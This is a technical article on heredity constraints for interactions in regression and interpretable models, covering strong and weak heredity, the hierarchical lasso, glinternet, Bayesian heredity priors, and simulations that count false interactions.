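# Heredity constraints on feature interactions as a guard against spurious feature combinations

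## Main effects, interactions and the heredity rule

A heredity constraint lets a statistical model include an interaction between two features only if one or both of those features also have their own effect in the model. The rule comes from the statistics of designed experiments, where researchers vary many factors over a small number of runs, and developers of some interpretable machine-learning models have since adopted it. The name comes from an analogy with genetics that treats the single-feature effects as parents and the interaction as their child.

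Statisticians wanted the heredity rule because it made searches smaller and models easier to read. It might also guard against spurious feature combinations, which are joint patterns that a model learns even though they don't reflect a lasting dependence of the outcome on those features. Whether it does depends a good deal on why a combination is spurious, which can be for several different reasons.

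### The pairwise model

*A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) opens with a doctor who uses two symptoms to judge whether a patient has a certain disease. Either symptom alone is a moderate sign, and the two together make the doctor confident. Suppose the symptoms are fever and a rash, and the disease is present in 5% of patients with neither symptom, 20% of those with exactly one, and 80% of those with both. If the effects of the symptoms added up, each would contribute 15 percentage points, and 35% of patients with both would have the disease. The remaining 45 points come from the combination.

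The pairwise model writes this down for any number of features:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} \theta_{jk}\, x_j x_k$$

Here $y$ is the predicted outcome, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is that feature's own coefficient, and $\theta_{jk}$ is the coefficient on the product $x_j x_k$. If $\theta_{jk}$ is zero, a change in $x_j$ shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the value of $x_k$; otherwise the amount depends on $x_k$.

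A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone, averaged over the others. An interaction is the part that depends jointly on two or more features and that no sum of single-feature parts can reproduce. For features with two levels, Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, calculates both from the effect of one feature at each level of the other. Suppose fever raises the risk by 60 percentage points (from 20% to 80%) among patients with a rash and by 15 points (from 5% to 20%) among those without. The main effect of fever is the average, 37.5 points, and the interaction is half the difference, 22.5 points. An interaction can also be negative, as when two symptoms carry the same information and the second adds nothing to the first.

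If the analyst codes each symptom as −1 for absent and +1 for present, the coefficients in the pairwise model are half of these quantities. A different coding gives different coefficients, so the choice of coding can determine whether a model satisfies heredity, as *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) points out.

Some interactions, called pure interactions, have no main effects behind them. An example is a hallway light with a switch at each end. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but knowing the position of only one doesn't help predict whether the light is on. In the −1/+1 coding the light is $y = x_1 x_2$, which is exclusive-or in logic, and both main effects are zero if each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Methods that look at features one by one have trouble finding pure interactions. *Pure interaction effects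 unseen by Random Forests* (2024) examines decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time and choose whichever split helps most. Neither switch helps on its own, so when other features are available the algorithm will probably never split on either.

### Strong and weak heredity

The parent effects of an interaction are the main effects of the features that take part in it. With hats marking the coefficients of the fitted model, the rule has two forms:

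- Strong heredity: an interaction needs both parents, so $\hat\theta_{jk} = 0$ whenever $\hat\beta_j$ or $\hat\beta_k$ is zero.
- Weak heredity: one parent is enough, so $\hat\theta_{jk}$ has to be zero only when $\hat\beta_j = \hat\beta_k = 0$.

A textbook chapter, *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions*, illustrates the difference with three features of which only $x_1$ has a main effect. Weak heredity then allows $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ but excludes $x_2x_3$, while strong heredity excludes all three. Neither form requires an interaction, so a model with only main effects satisfies both.

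General-purpose selection methods do not automatically satisfy the heredity rule. The lasso is a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero by penalizing their total size. It treats a product of features like any other column. On a standard data set of community crime rates, *Stagewise Adaptive Boosting* (2026) reports an average violation rate of 0.86 for the lasso. A boosting method that enforced strong heredity predicted about as well.

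Software can guarantee that a model's estimated coefficients obey heredity, but the true coefficients may not. *An Efficient Variable Selection Approach for Analyzing Designed Experiments* (Yuan, Joseph and Lin, 2005) states heredity as a claim about the true effects, in which an interaction can be active only if one or both of its parent effects are active too. How often that holds is an empirical question, and exceptions are easy to write down. *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* (Chipman, 1995) gives one from the atmospheric sciences, where relations of the form $Y = A\exp(BC)$ occur. Taking logarithms gives $\log A + BC$, a linear model with the product $BC$ and no separate term for $B$ or $C$.

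Heredity often appears alongside two related principles, and people confuse them. Effect sparsity holds that only a few effects matter. Effect hierarchy holds that low-order effects tend to matter more than high-order ones, so main effects usually outweigh pairwise interactions, and pairwise interactions usually outweigh three-way ones. Neither principle implies heredity or follows from it. With thirty features available, the model $y = 5x_1x_2$ is very sparse because it has only one effect, but it violates both strong and weak heredity. The model $y = 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 5x_1x_2$ satisfies strong heredity, but its interaction is much larger than either main effect, contrary to effect hierarchy. A model with every main effect and every interaction satisfies strong heredity but is not sparse.

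The terminology adds to the confusion. Bien and colleagues call the two forms of heredity "strong hierarchy" and "weak hierarchy", as does the more recent *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025), but neither term refers to effect hierarchy.

### Where the rule came from

The oldest argument for the rule concerns what a model means. In *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, Nelder (1977) considered a table with the levels of one factor as rows and those of another as columns. The row and column averages are the main effects, so the main effects lie within the space of the interaction whatever the data. Nelder called this relation marginality. An analyst who keeps the interaction but sets its main effects to zero assumes that the cells of the table vary while the row averages all happen to be equal, and so do the column averages. Nelder considered such models "of no practical interest".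 Peixoto (1987) made a similar demand of polynomial regressions, calling a model "well-formulated" if it keeps the lower-order terms beneath every higher-order term. Neither argument relies on noise or false discoveries.

The Plackett–Burman design, a popular design for screening experiments, tests up to 11 two-level factors in 12 runs. Yuan and colleagues count 11 main effects and 55 pairwise interactions to sort out from those 12 observations. The column for each main effect also has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3 with each of the 45 interactions that do not involve it, so many different models fit the data about equally well. Wu recalls that he and Michael Hamada had been stuck on this problem since the late 1980s. In 1990 they thought of requiring an interaction to have at least one parent main effect in the model. Hamada tried it and came back the next day with much cleaner results, and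 the two published the method in 1992 as *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*.

One of their examples was an experiment on the fatigue life of repaired castings, with seven factors and 12 runs. The model with factor F alone explained 45% of the variance. Adding the interaction of F with a factor G raised that to 90%, and G had no main effect in the model, so the result satisfies only weak heredity. But the model was fitted to the same 12 observations used to choose the interaction, and a search through enough candidates will usually find something that fits. Heredity shortens the list of candidates. With F as the only main effect, 6 of the 21 interactions remain eligible under the weak form.

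Chipman named the "strong" and "weak" forms of heredity and identified Hamada and Wu's principle as the weak form. He also expressed the rule as a prior belief, in which the probability that an interaction is active depends on which of its parents are active.

### Three kinds of spurious combination

A chance interaction is one that an algorithm selects because of noise in a finite sample. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) describes how large correlations arise between an outcome and unrelated features when there are enough features to choose from. Including interactions adds many more candidates and so increases this risk. According to *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features even when the data contain none, because it also fits noise. As a test, the paper proposes training the same algorithm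 on independent data to see whether the interaction reappears, since chance interactions mostly do not.

A substitute interaction stands in for a curved main effect when two features are correlated, and it recurs across samples. Suppose the heating cost of a house grows with the square of its floor area, and the number of rooms closely tracks floor area. Then the product of area and rooms predicts the cost nearly as well as area squared, and an algorithm may choose the product although the number of rooms has no effect on the cost. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) describes this mechanism and warns that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions of this sort. So checking predictive accuracy or replication does not expose them. *Beyond Interaction Scores* even counts an interaction as real for the model if the algorithm learns it on every sample, including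 when it arises from a correlated pair.

The third kind, the unstable combination, predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so once the data distribution changes. Suppose the doctor's records all come from one winter in which an outbreak hit a single town. Fever together with that town's postcode then predicts the disease well, and another batch of records from the same winter would confirm it. By the next winter the outbreak is over and the postcode adds nothing. The pattern was real in the population that produced the data, and it failed because that population changed, not because of sampling noise or a curved effect that the combination was imitating.

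"Spurious" mostly refers to chance and substitute interactions in the statistics literature on interactions, and to instability, or something close to it, in machine-learning work on robustness. Bell and Wang (2024) trace how the meaning changed in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to coincidence or a third variable. Very few of the machine-learning papers in their survey relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalize, was not what a human would use, or was harmful.

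A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but not in the practical one. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which correlate because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is reliable and can be used for prediction. They also discuss a pneumonia detector that illustrates the practical concern. It had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray, and hospitals differ in where they put it.

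Robustness research usually considers spurious correlations one attribute at a time. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), for example, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not truly predict it. An unstable combination is the same kind of association, but between the label and features that act jointly.

### Counting the candidates

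The main argument for heredity as a guard against chance interactions is that it reduces the number of possible models. Three features have three main effects and three pairwise interactions, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible models. By Chipman's formulas, weak heredity permits 45 of them and strong heredity 18. An analyst who adopts either form gives the excluded models a prior probability of zero.

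Thirty features form $30 \times 29 / 2 = 435$ pairs. If ten of the features have main effects, strong heredity admits only the 45 pairs drawn from those ten. Weak heredity excludes the 190 pairs drawn entirely from the other twenty and keeps 245. If no interaction is real and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, testing every eligible pair produces on average about 22 false positives with no heredity rule, 12 under weak heredity and 2 under strong heredity.

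| Rule | Eligible pairs | Expected false interactions |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 435 | about 22 |
| Weak heredity | 245 | about 12 |
| Strong heredity | 45 | about 2 |

Heredity reduces the number of tests without making each one more reliable. An analyst could also get down to two false interactions by keeping all 435 pairs and cutting the false-positive rate to about 0.5%. However, a stricter threshold makes every real interaction harder to detect, while heredity leaves detection unchanged for eligible pairs and never tests the rest. Heredity therefore works well if most real interactions have parent main effects, but poorly where pure interactions are common. For this reason, *BOLT-SSI* (2019), a method for screening very large numbers of pairs, drops the heredity assumption.

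The table also assumes the ten main effects are known, but in practice the analyst has to find them. *LIT-LVM* (2025) describes this approach as selecting features by their main effects and then considering only interactions between the selected features. Selecting one false main effect adds 10 eligible pairs under strong heredity and 19 under weak heredity. At a 5% false positive rate, that means an average of half an extra false interaction under strong heredity and about one under weak. Missing one real main effect excludes nine pairs under strong heredity, including any real interactions among them.

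Heredity constraints improve the accuracy of the estimated function much less than they reduce the number of false terms. *High-dimensional Adaptive Minimax Sparse Estimation with Interactions* (2018) derives the rate at which the best possible estimator's worst-case error shrinks. The part of that error due to interactions is proportional to $r(1 + \log(K/r))/n$, where $r$ is the number of real interactions, $K$ the number of eligible ones and $n$ the sample size. Because $K$ enters through a logarithm, cutting the candidates tenfold reduces the error by less than tenfold. With five real interactions and the pair counts above, strong heredity lowers this term by about two fifths and weak heredity by about a tenth. The paper concludes that strong heredity improves the overall rate only in certain situations, and that weak heredity often makes no difference to it.

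This arithmetic applies only to chance interactions, since the 5% is how often noise alone passes the test. Substitute interactions and unstable combinations have other causes, and given enough data from the training distribution, they will pass nearly every time they are eligible. Heredity can protect against them only by making them ineligible, which depends on whether their features have main effects.

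## How estimators and priors enforce heredity

The count of eligible pairs was based on an analyst who first chooses the main effects and then excludes every pair that lacks parents. Some software works that way, but most newer methods estimate main effects and interactions together, with heredity built into a constraint, a penalty or a prior distribution. The fitted models satisfy the same rule, but the methods differ greatly in how easily they select an interaction whose parents have no effect, and how well heredity guards against chance interactions depends on this difference. Stepwise selection excludes such an interaction from the search, the hierarchical lasso requires stronger evidence for it, and at least one popular method selects it as easily as it would without the rule.

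### The hierarchical lasso

The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimize half the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The analyst sets $\lambda$, usually by checking predictions on held-out data. Call the signal $s$ of a column its inner product with the part of the outcome that the other terms leave unexplained. If every column has length one, the lasso coefficient is

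$$\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\max(|s|-\lambda,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a signal of 1.5 gives a coefficient of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8 gives zero. Bien and colleagues call the method the all-pairs lasso when the columns include all products of two features.

Their hierarchical lasso starts from an additional constraint on each feature $j$:

$$\sum_k |\theta_{jk}| \le |\beta_j|$$

The size of a feature's main effect limits the total size of its interactions. If $\beta_j$ is zero, every interaction of feature $j$ is zero too. Because $\theta_{jk}$ and $\theta_{kj}$ are the same number, each interaction counts toward the limits of both parents, which gives strong heredity. The constraint is also stricter than heredity. The model $y = 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 5x_1x_2$ satisfies strong heredity, but its interaction coefficient is fifty times the limit for each feature.

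In this form the problem is hard to solve because the allowed set is not convex, meaning that the average of two allowed solutions can fall outside it. For a single interaction, $\beta = 1, \theta = 1$ and $\beta = -1, \theta = 1$ both meet the constraint, but their average, $\beta = 0, \theta = 1$, does not. Bien and colleagues therefore write each main effect as a difference of two non-negative numbers, $\beta_j = \beta_j^+ - \beta_j^-$, and use their sum, $\beta_j^+ + \beta_j^-$, for both the budget and the penalty. If one of the two numbers always had to be zero, the sum would equal $|\beta_j|$ and the problem would be unchanged. The relaxed version drops that requirement, so a main effect of 0.1 can be written as 2.55 minus 2.45, which gives it a budget of 5 but also a penalty as large as for a main effect of 5.

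The same estimator has an equivalent form with no explicit constraint, in which the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j \max\Big(|\beta_j|,\ \sum_k |\theta_{jk}|\Big) + \lambda \sum_{j<k} |\theta_{jk}|$$

A main effect adds nothing to this penalty until it exceeds the total of that feature's interactions.

The argument for heredity would fail if $\beta_j^+$ and $\beta_j^-$ were equal and positive, because the main effect would then be zero while the budget was not. Bien and colleagues prove that this happens with probability zero when the outcome is continuous and the objective includes a tiny additional squared penalty. The proof guarantees only that the parent's coefficient is nonzero, so the coefficient can still be negligible.

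Removing the requirement that $\theta_{jk}$ and $\theta_{kj}$ be equal gives weak heredity. The first counts only against feature $j$'s budget and the second only against feature $k$'s, and the model uses their average as the coefficient of the product. One parent with a large enough budget can then support the interaction alone.

### How the thresholds move

The optimality conditions of the hierarchical lasso look like those of the plain lasso with different thresholds. Under strong heredity they are

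- $\lambda - \alpha_j$ for the main effect of feature $j$,
- $\lambda + \alpha_j + \alpha_k$ for the interaction of features $j$ and $k$.

The number $\alpha_j$ measures how much the objective would improve if feature $j$ had a slightly larger budget. When the feature does not use its full budget, $\alpha_j$ is zero and the procedure treats the feature just as the plain lasso would.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha_j = \alpha_k = 0.4$, the interaction threshold is 1.8, so the method drops an interaction with a signal of 1.5. The main-effect threshold is 0.6, so it keeps a main effect with a signal of 0.8 and gives it a coefficient of 0.2. The plain lasso would keep the interaction and drop the main effect. Since $\alpha_j$ is positive only when the budget is used up, feature $j$ must have other interactions that already add up to 0.2.

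Under weak heredity, the interaction threshold is $\lambda + 2\min(\alpha_j, \alpha_k)$. If $\alpha_j = 0.4$ but feature $k$'s budget is not fully used, so that $\alpha_k = 0$, the threshold stays at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 1.4 under strong heredity.

A main-effect threshold cannot fall below zero, so no $\alpha_j$ can exceed $\lambda$, and the interaction threshold never rises above $3\lambda$. The penalty formula gives the same limit, because an interaction whose parents have no signal and no other interactions adds its size to the penalty three times, once through each parent and once by itself. A pure interaction with a signal of 3.5 therefore enters the model at $\lambda = 1$. By then the thresholds of its two parents have dropped to zero, so noise in the data gives both parents small coefficients, and the model satisfies strong heredity even though neither parent has a real effect.

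Suppose again that ten of thirty features have large main effects and no interaction is real, and also that the columns are uncorrelated and noise alone exceeds $\lambda$ 5% of the time. The 45 pairs among the ten keep the plain threshold and produce about 2 false interactions, as before. With these thresholds, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to roughly 0.7% for the 200 pairs with one real parent, and to roughly 0.1% for the 190 pairs with none. In total, the hierarchical lasso produces about 4 false interactions without ruling out any pair, compared with 22 for the plain lasso and 2 for an analyst who excludes all pairs without two parents.

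Bien and colleagues describe the constraint as a form of regularization, and they support this with a result on degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom measure how closely the fitted values follow the noise. Formally, they are the covariance between observed and fitted values, summed over the observations and divided by the noise variance. For the all-pairs lasso, when observations outnumber terms and no column is redundant, they equal the expected number of nonzero terms. For the strong hierarchical lasso, Bien and colleagues derive an unbiased estimate that is at most

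$$\text{main effects} + \text{interactions} - \text{main effects with a used-up budget}$$

where the last group includes only features for which one of $\beta_j^+$ and $\beta_j^-$ is zero and the other is not. A model with five main effects and four interactions, in which two of the main effects have used-up budgets, therefore counts as at most 7 rather than 9. A main effect that the constraint forces into the model adds nothing to the count. In a check with 10,000 simulated outcomes, the average of this bound was indistinguishable by eye from the average of the estimate.

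The discount does not apply to a pure interaction, because both parts of its parents are then positive. A low count means that a hierarchical model of a given size has fitted less noise than expected from its number of terms, but it does not identify which of the selected interactions are false.

Bien and colleagues also wanted the constraint for a practical reason. A hierarchical model reuses features, so people who apply it have fewer features to measure. When olive oils were classified by eight fatty acids, five-term models used about four of the acids under the hierarchical lasso and six under the all-pairs lasso.

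### Other penalties and stepwise selection

Hazimeh and Mazumder (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Interactions at Scale*, argue that the budget is too tight. They start from an exact formulation with an on/off variable $z$ for every term and the conditions $z_{jk} \le z_j$ and $z_{jk} \le z_k$, so an interaction can be on only if both parents are on. Each term that is on adds a fixed penalty. This problem is NP-hard, so they relax it to a convex one in which only a feature's largest interaction, not the sum of its interactions, counts against its main effect. Their algorithm handles 50,000 features, or more than a billion pairs.

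They also show that the hierarchical lasso is a relaxation of a stricter on/off problem, in which $\sum_k z_{jk} \le z_j$, so each feature can take part in at most one interaction. Hazimeh and Mazumder conclude that the hierarchical lasso shrinks interactions too much. Bien and colleagues had considered the looser constraint but rejected it because it could produce too many interactions relative to main effects.

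Suppose a feature has no signal of its own, but its interactions with three others each have a signal of 1.5. The three partners have large main effects, and every penalty is set to 1. The hierarchical lasso drops all three interactions, since each would need a signal above 2. The looser penalty keeps all three, because they share the penalty for the missing parent. This helps if the feature really does modify the effects of the other three, but if the signals are noise, the model now includes three chance interactions.

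Choi, Li and Zhu (2010) took a different route and wrote each interaction as a product:

$$\theta_{jk} = \gamma_{jk}\,\beta_j\,\beta_k$$

One estimator writes each interaction coefficient as $\theta_{jk} = \gamma_{jk}\beta_j\beta_k$ and penalizes both the $\beta$s and the $\gamma$s. If either main effect is zero, so is the interaction. An interaction of size 1 needs $\gamma = 0.25$ if both main effects are 2, but $\gamma = 100$ if both are 0.1. Tiny main effects therefore do little to help an interaction enter the model, and a pure interaction incurs a very large penalty. The problem is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one. *Group Regularized Estimation under Structural Hierarchy* (She, Wang and Jiang, 2014) also describes the algorithm as slow on large problems. A suggested form for weak heredity is $\theta_{jk} = \gamma_{jk}(\beta_j^2 + \beta_k^2)$,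 where the sum in parentheses is zero only if both main effects are.

Group penalties rely on a different property. The group lasso penalizes the Euclidean length of a set of coefficients, such as $\sqrt{\beta^2 + \theta^2}$ for a main effect $\beta$ and an interaction $\theta$, and usually sets either all of them to zero or none. VANISH (Radchenko and James, 2010) groups each main effect with all of that feature's interactions and adds a separate penalty on the interactions. An interaction can therefore be zero when its main effect is not, but a main effect is essentially never zero when one of its interactions is nonzero. This is because once $\theta$ is nonzero, $\sqrt{\beta^2+\theta^2}$ barely changes as $\beta$ moves away from zero, so even a very weak signal makes $\beta$ nonzero.

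She and colleagues explain why this yields strong heredity. If $\beta_j = 0$, the whole group for feature $j$ is zero, including $\theta_{jk}$. Symmetry then makes $\theta_{kj}$ zero as well, so the product $x_jx_k$ drops out of the model. Without symmetry, $\theta_{kj}$ could remain nonzero in the group for feature $k$, so only weak heredity holds. They also correct Bien and colleagues' account of VANISH, which penalizes the size of each term's contribution to the predictions rather than its coefficient. The two penalties differ because the product of two standardized columns is generally not standardized.

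*Convex Modeling of Interactions with Strong Heredity* (Haris, Witten and Simon, 2018) puts several of these methods in one framework, which applies one penalty to the rows of a table of coefficients and another to the columns. The hierarchical lasso is a special case, as is VANISH when all effects are linear and all terms have the same scale. The framework shows that a feature's main effect has an outsized influence on whether the hierarchical lasso drops the feature altogether, whereas under a group penalty it counts the same as any one interaction.

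Lim and Hastie (2013) introduced the R package glinternet in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*. It gives each interaction its own copies of both parent effects and puts the interaction coefficient and the two copies in one group. A feature's final main effect is the sum of all its copies. When an interaction enters the model, its copies enter too, so strong heredity holds. Lim and Hastie designed the method for continuous features and for categorical features with any number of levels.

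Glinternet selects an interaction as a group with its two parents when the combined length of their three signals exceeds $\lambda$. If the parents have no signal, that length is the size of the interaction's own signal, so the interaction faces the same threshold as in the plain lasso. Noise in the parents' columns can help an interaction enter. For example, three signals of 0.7 have a combined length of about 1.2, so at $\lambda = 1$ glinternet would select the interaction, while the plain lasso would select nothing. An analyst would probably choose a larger $\lambda$ for glinternet, but that would also raise the threshold for main effects.

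Stepwise selection is the oldest and strictest approach. The forward version adds one term at a time and considers an interaction only after both parents are in the model, however strong the interaction's own signal is. In Bien and colleagues' method, by contrast, a strong interaction can "pull" itself into the model. In their simulations, forward selection was much more sensitive to violations of heredity. Lim and Hastie note that boosted trees with two levels of splits work in a similar order to forward selection, since a tree has to split on one feature before it can reach an interaction.

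Other multi-step procedures select terms without a heredity rule and then add any missing main effects. The final model satisfies strong heredity, but adding main effects does not remove any interactions, real or spurious.

| Method | How it links interaction and parents | Signal a pure interaction needs if all penalties are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lasso | No link | 1 |
| glinternet | Copies of both parents enter with the interaction | 1 |
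| Hierarchical lasso | Sum of a feature's interactions limited by its budget | 3 |
| Hazimeh and Mazumder | Largest interaction of a feature limited by its budget | 3 |
| Forward stepwise | Both parents have to enter first | Not eligible |

The figures assume uncorrelated columns, parents with no signal at all, and no other interactions for either feature.

### Heredity as a prior distribution

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each set of coefficients is before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. Chipman gives each term a hidden label, active or inactive. An inactive coefficient has a narrow normal prior around zero, and an active one has a much wider prior. The heredity belief for an interaction of A and B consists of four probabilities that the interaction is active: $p_{00}$ when neither parent is active, $p_{01}$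 when only B is, $p_{10}$ when only A is, and $p_{11}$ when both are. Strong heredity sets the first three to zero, while weak heredity sets only $p_{00}$ to zero.

Chipman also proposed relaxed versions that replace the zeros with a small number $\varepsilon$, partly because of exceptions like the atmospheric formula. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p_{11} = 0.25$. The prior odds against the interaction are then 3 to 1 when both parents are active and 99 to 1 when neither is, so the evidence for the interaction must be 33 times as strong in the second case to reach the same posterior odds.

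Even the version with exact zeros can still fit a pure interaction. It excludes the model that contains AB alone but allows the model with A, B and AB, in which the coefficients of A and B can be close to zero. If each main effect has a 25% chance of being active and $p_{11}$ is 25%, that model has a prior probability of 1/64, compared with 36/64 for the model with no terms. These odds of 36 to 1 against the model with the interaction are no worse than under the relaxed rule, although the posterior also penalizes the two unneeded main effects.

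With enough data, the interaction enters the model. In *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery*, Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez (2026) cite an earlier theorem that under strong heredity, the posterior concentrates on the smallest permitted model that contains the truth. Under weak heredity, several such models may remain in competition. For example, if only the interaction AB has an effect, a model with A and AB would do as well as one with B and AB.

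In *Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models*, Griffin and Brown (2013) give every coefficient a normal prior centered on zero, with a variance that reflects the term's importance, instead of labeling terms active or inactive. For strong heredity, an interaction's variance is proportional to the product of its parents' scale factors, and for weak heredity to their average. If the parents have factors of 1 and 0.01, the product is 0.01 and the average is about 0.5. If both have 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and the average is 0.01. Each interaction also has its own factor, which can be large enough to offset small parent factors. Griffin and Brown wanted a version of heredity that "allows the data to contradict the assertion". The prior links the sizes of the effects but not their signs.

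### Inherited local shrinkage

Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez build on the horseshoe prior, in which the standard deviation of each coefficient is the product of the noise level, a global scale that all terms share, and a local scale for that term. The local scales have a heavy-tailed distribution, so most coefficients shrink almost to zero while a few large ones barely shrink. Inherited local shrinkage also requires that the local scale of a term not exceed that of any of its parents. If two features have local scales of 2 and 0.1, their interaction has a local scale of at most 0.1.

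The condition extends to terms of any order. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ has the parents $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, and if either parent is strongly shrunk, so is $x_1^2x_2$. The analyst only has to list each term's parents, whereas Griffin and Brown's approach needs new variance formulas and tuning parameters for every additional level.

In the main simulation, Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez generated 500 data sets of 30 observations each, with four times as much variance from signal as from noise. The candidate terms were main effects, squares and products, and the true model always satisfied strong heredity. They counted a term as selected by the Bayesian methods if its posterior mean was more than half the size of its ordinary least-squares estimate, and by the hierarchical lasso if its coefficient was nonzero.

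| Method | Real terms selected | Irrelevant terms selected | False share of selected terms | Terms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited local shrinkage | 89.4% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 80.7% |
| Hierarchical lasso | 97.9% | 57.1% | 36.8% | 70.4% |
| Griffin and Brown's prior | 71.6% | 23.1% | 24.4% | 74.2% |
| Horseshoe without heredity | 85.2% | 42.1% | 33.1% | 71.5% |

The methods in the first and last rows differ only in the cap on local scales, so they give the most informative comparison. With the cap, the share of irrelevant terms selected fell from 42.1% to 28.0%, and the share of real terms selected rose slightly. The hierarchical lasso's poor false-positive rate is harder to interpret, because even a tiny nonzero coefficient counted against it. The percentages also combine main effects, squares and products, so they do not give the rate of false interactions. Heredity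 held in every data set, so the experiment measures only how much the assumption helps when it is true.

A second simulation used one data set of 150 observations, with four features and terms up to the fourth order. The true terms included $x_2x_3^2$ but not its parent $x_3^2$. The method recovered the true structure. It estimated the coefficient of $x_3^2$ as close to zero but left its local scale large, because a small scale would have suppressed $x_2x_3^2$ as well. It also sharply shrank the irrelevant terms involving $x_4$, although $x_4$ itself had a strong effect. The cap therefore limits scales strictly but coefficients only loosely, so a term can have a large effect even when its parent has none.

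### Hard exclusion and soft discouragement

Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation*, write a hard and a soft version of the same constraint. Their prior divides the variance that the model is expected to explain into shares $\phi$, one for each term. Heredity requires the share of an interaction to be no larger than the geometric mean of its parents' shares, $\phi_{12} \le \sqrt{\phi_1\phi_2}$. The hard version gives zero probability to any violation. In the soft version, for two features, a violation multiplies the prior density by

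$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{3s}\left[\log\frac{\phi_{12}}{\sqrt{\phi_1\phi_2}}\right]^2\right)$$

where the analyst chooses $s$. Suppose each parent has a share of 0.2 and the interaction has 0.6, three times the limit. With $s = 1$ the density falls to about 67% of its unconstrained value, and with $s = 0.1$ to about 2%. As $s$ approaches zero, the soft version turns into the hard one. Aguilar and colleagues suggest simulating from the prior and choosing $s$ so that large violations are as rare as the analyst believes them to be. They also prove, for regression with normal errors, that the posterior still converges to the true coefficients when those violate the constraint.

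Hardness in this sense concerns the prior variances. With two features, even the hard version lets the interaction have a third of the total variance, provided each parent also has a third, and the parents' actual coefficients can still be near zero. Chipman's exact zeros and the hierarchical lasso also allow near-zero parent coefficients. These methods restrict which combinations of terms or scales can occur, so they allow a pure interaction if its parents are included too. Only procedures that choose the main effects first, without regard to the interactions, exclude pure interactions altogether.

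Discouraging interactions that violate heredity may be better than excluding them when the concern is chance interactions. The signal from a chance interaction stays about the same size as the sample grows, so a threshold two or three times higher removes nearly all of them. The signal from a real pure interaction grows with the square root of the sample size and eventually passes any fixed threshold. Exclusion removes slightly more false interactions, but it misses real pure ones however large the sample is.

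Substitute interactions, however, have signals that also grow with the sample. With enough houses, the product of floor area and number of rooms in the heating example will overcome any fixed handicap. Strong heredity would exclude the product if the number of rooms has not entered as a main effect, but weak heredity would allow it because it requires only one parent, floor area. A prior can also help if squares are among the candidates. Under inherited local shrinkage, the squared area has one parent and the product has two, so if the local scale for the number of rooms is small, the prior favors the square, which is the correct term. If the analyst leaves squares out, the model has no better way to represent the curve than the product.

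Heredity constraints do the least to keep out an unstable combination when each of its features predicts the label separately. In the doctor's winter records, fever is a sign of the disease, and the town with the outbreak has more cases than other towns, so both parents have main effects. Stepwise selection would make the combination eligible, and the hierarchical lasso would apply its lowest threshold as long as the budgets were not used up. In the product form and in Griffin and Brown's prior, large parent effects make the interaction easier to include.

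## Simulations in which the true interactions are known

In a simulation the researcher chooses the true model and can therefore count the false interactions a method selects. Judging by its thresholds, the hierarchical lasso should select fewer chance interactions than the plain lasso, but also fewer real pure interactions. The published simulations mostly show this pattern, but they also include a method that obeys strong heredity and still selects thousands of false interactions.

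### Four true models

Bien and colleagues simulated data sets with 100 observations and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They used four kinds of true model:

- Hierarchical: every real interaction has both parent effects.
- Anti-hierarchical: real interactions occur only between features without main effects.
- Interactions only: no feature has a main effect.
- Main effects only: there are no interactions.

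When the true model included main effects, ten features had them. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 1.5 for the main effects and about 1 for the interactions. Bien and colleagues ran 100 simulations and compared the lasso with forward stepwise selection, each in three versions: one with strong heredity, one with all pairs as candidates, and one with main effects only. For each method, they chose the setting whose predictions were closest to the true mean. The true mean is unknown in real data, so the results show each method at its best.

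| True model | Better predictor: hierarchical or all-pairs lasso | Stepwise selection with heredity |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Hierarchical | Among the best |
| Anti-hierarchical | Hierarchical | Similar to a main-effects model |
| Interactions only | All-pairs | Similar to a main-effects model |
| Main effects only | Hierarchical | Among the best |

Bien and colleagues expected the all-pairs methods to do best in the anti-hierarchical simulation, because every real interaction there violates heredity, and were surprised when they did not. The all-pairs lasso did find more of the real interactions. But main effects made up three quarters of the signal, and it missed main effects because 435 products competed with the 30 single features for selection.

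Noise products can hide a real main effect because they outnumber the single features. Suppose the columns are uncorrelated and each column's signal is measured in standard deviations of the noise. The largest signal is typically about 2.3 among 30 single features of pure noise and about 3.2 among their 435 pairwise products. A main effect with a signal of 2.8 would therefore stand out among the single features but not among the products. The all-pairs lasso applies the same threshold to both, so it drops this main effect at $\lambda = 3.2$ and keeps it at $\lambda = 2.5$ along with about five noise products.

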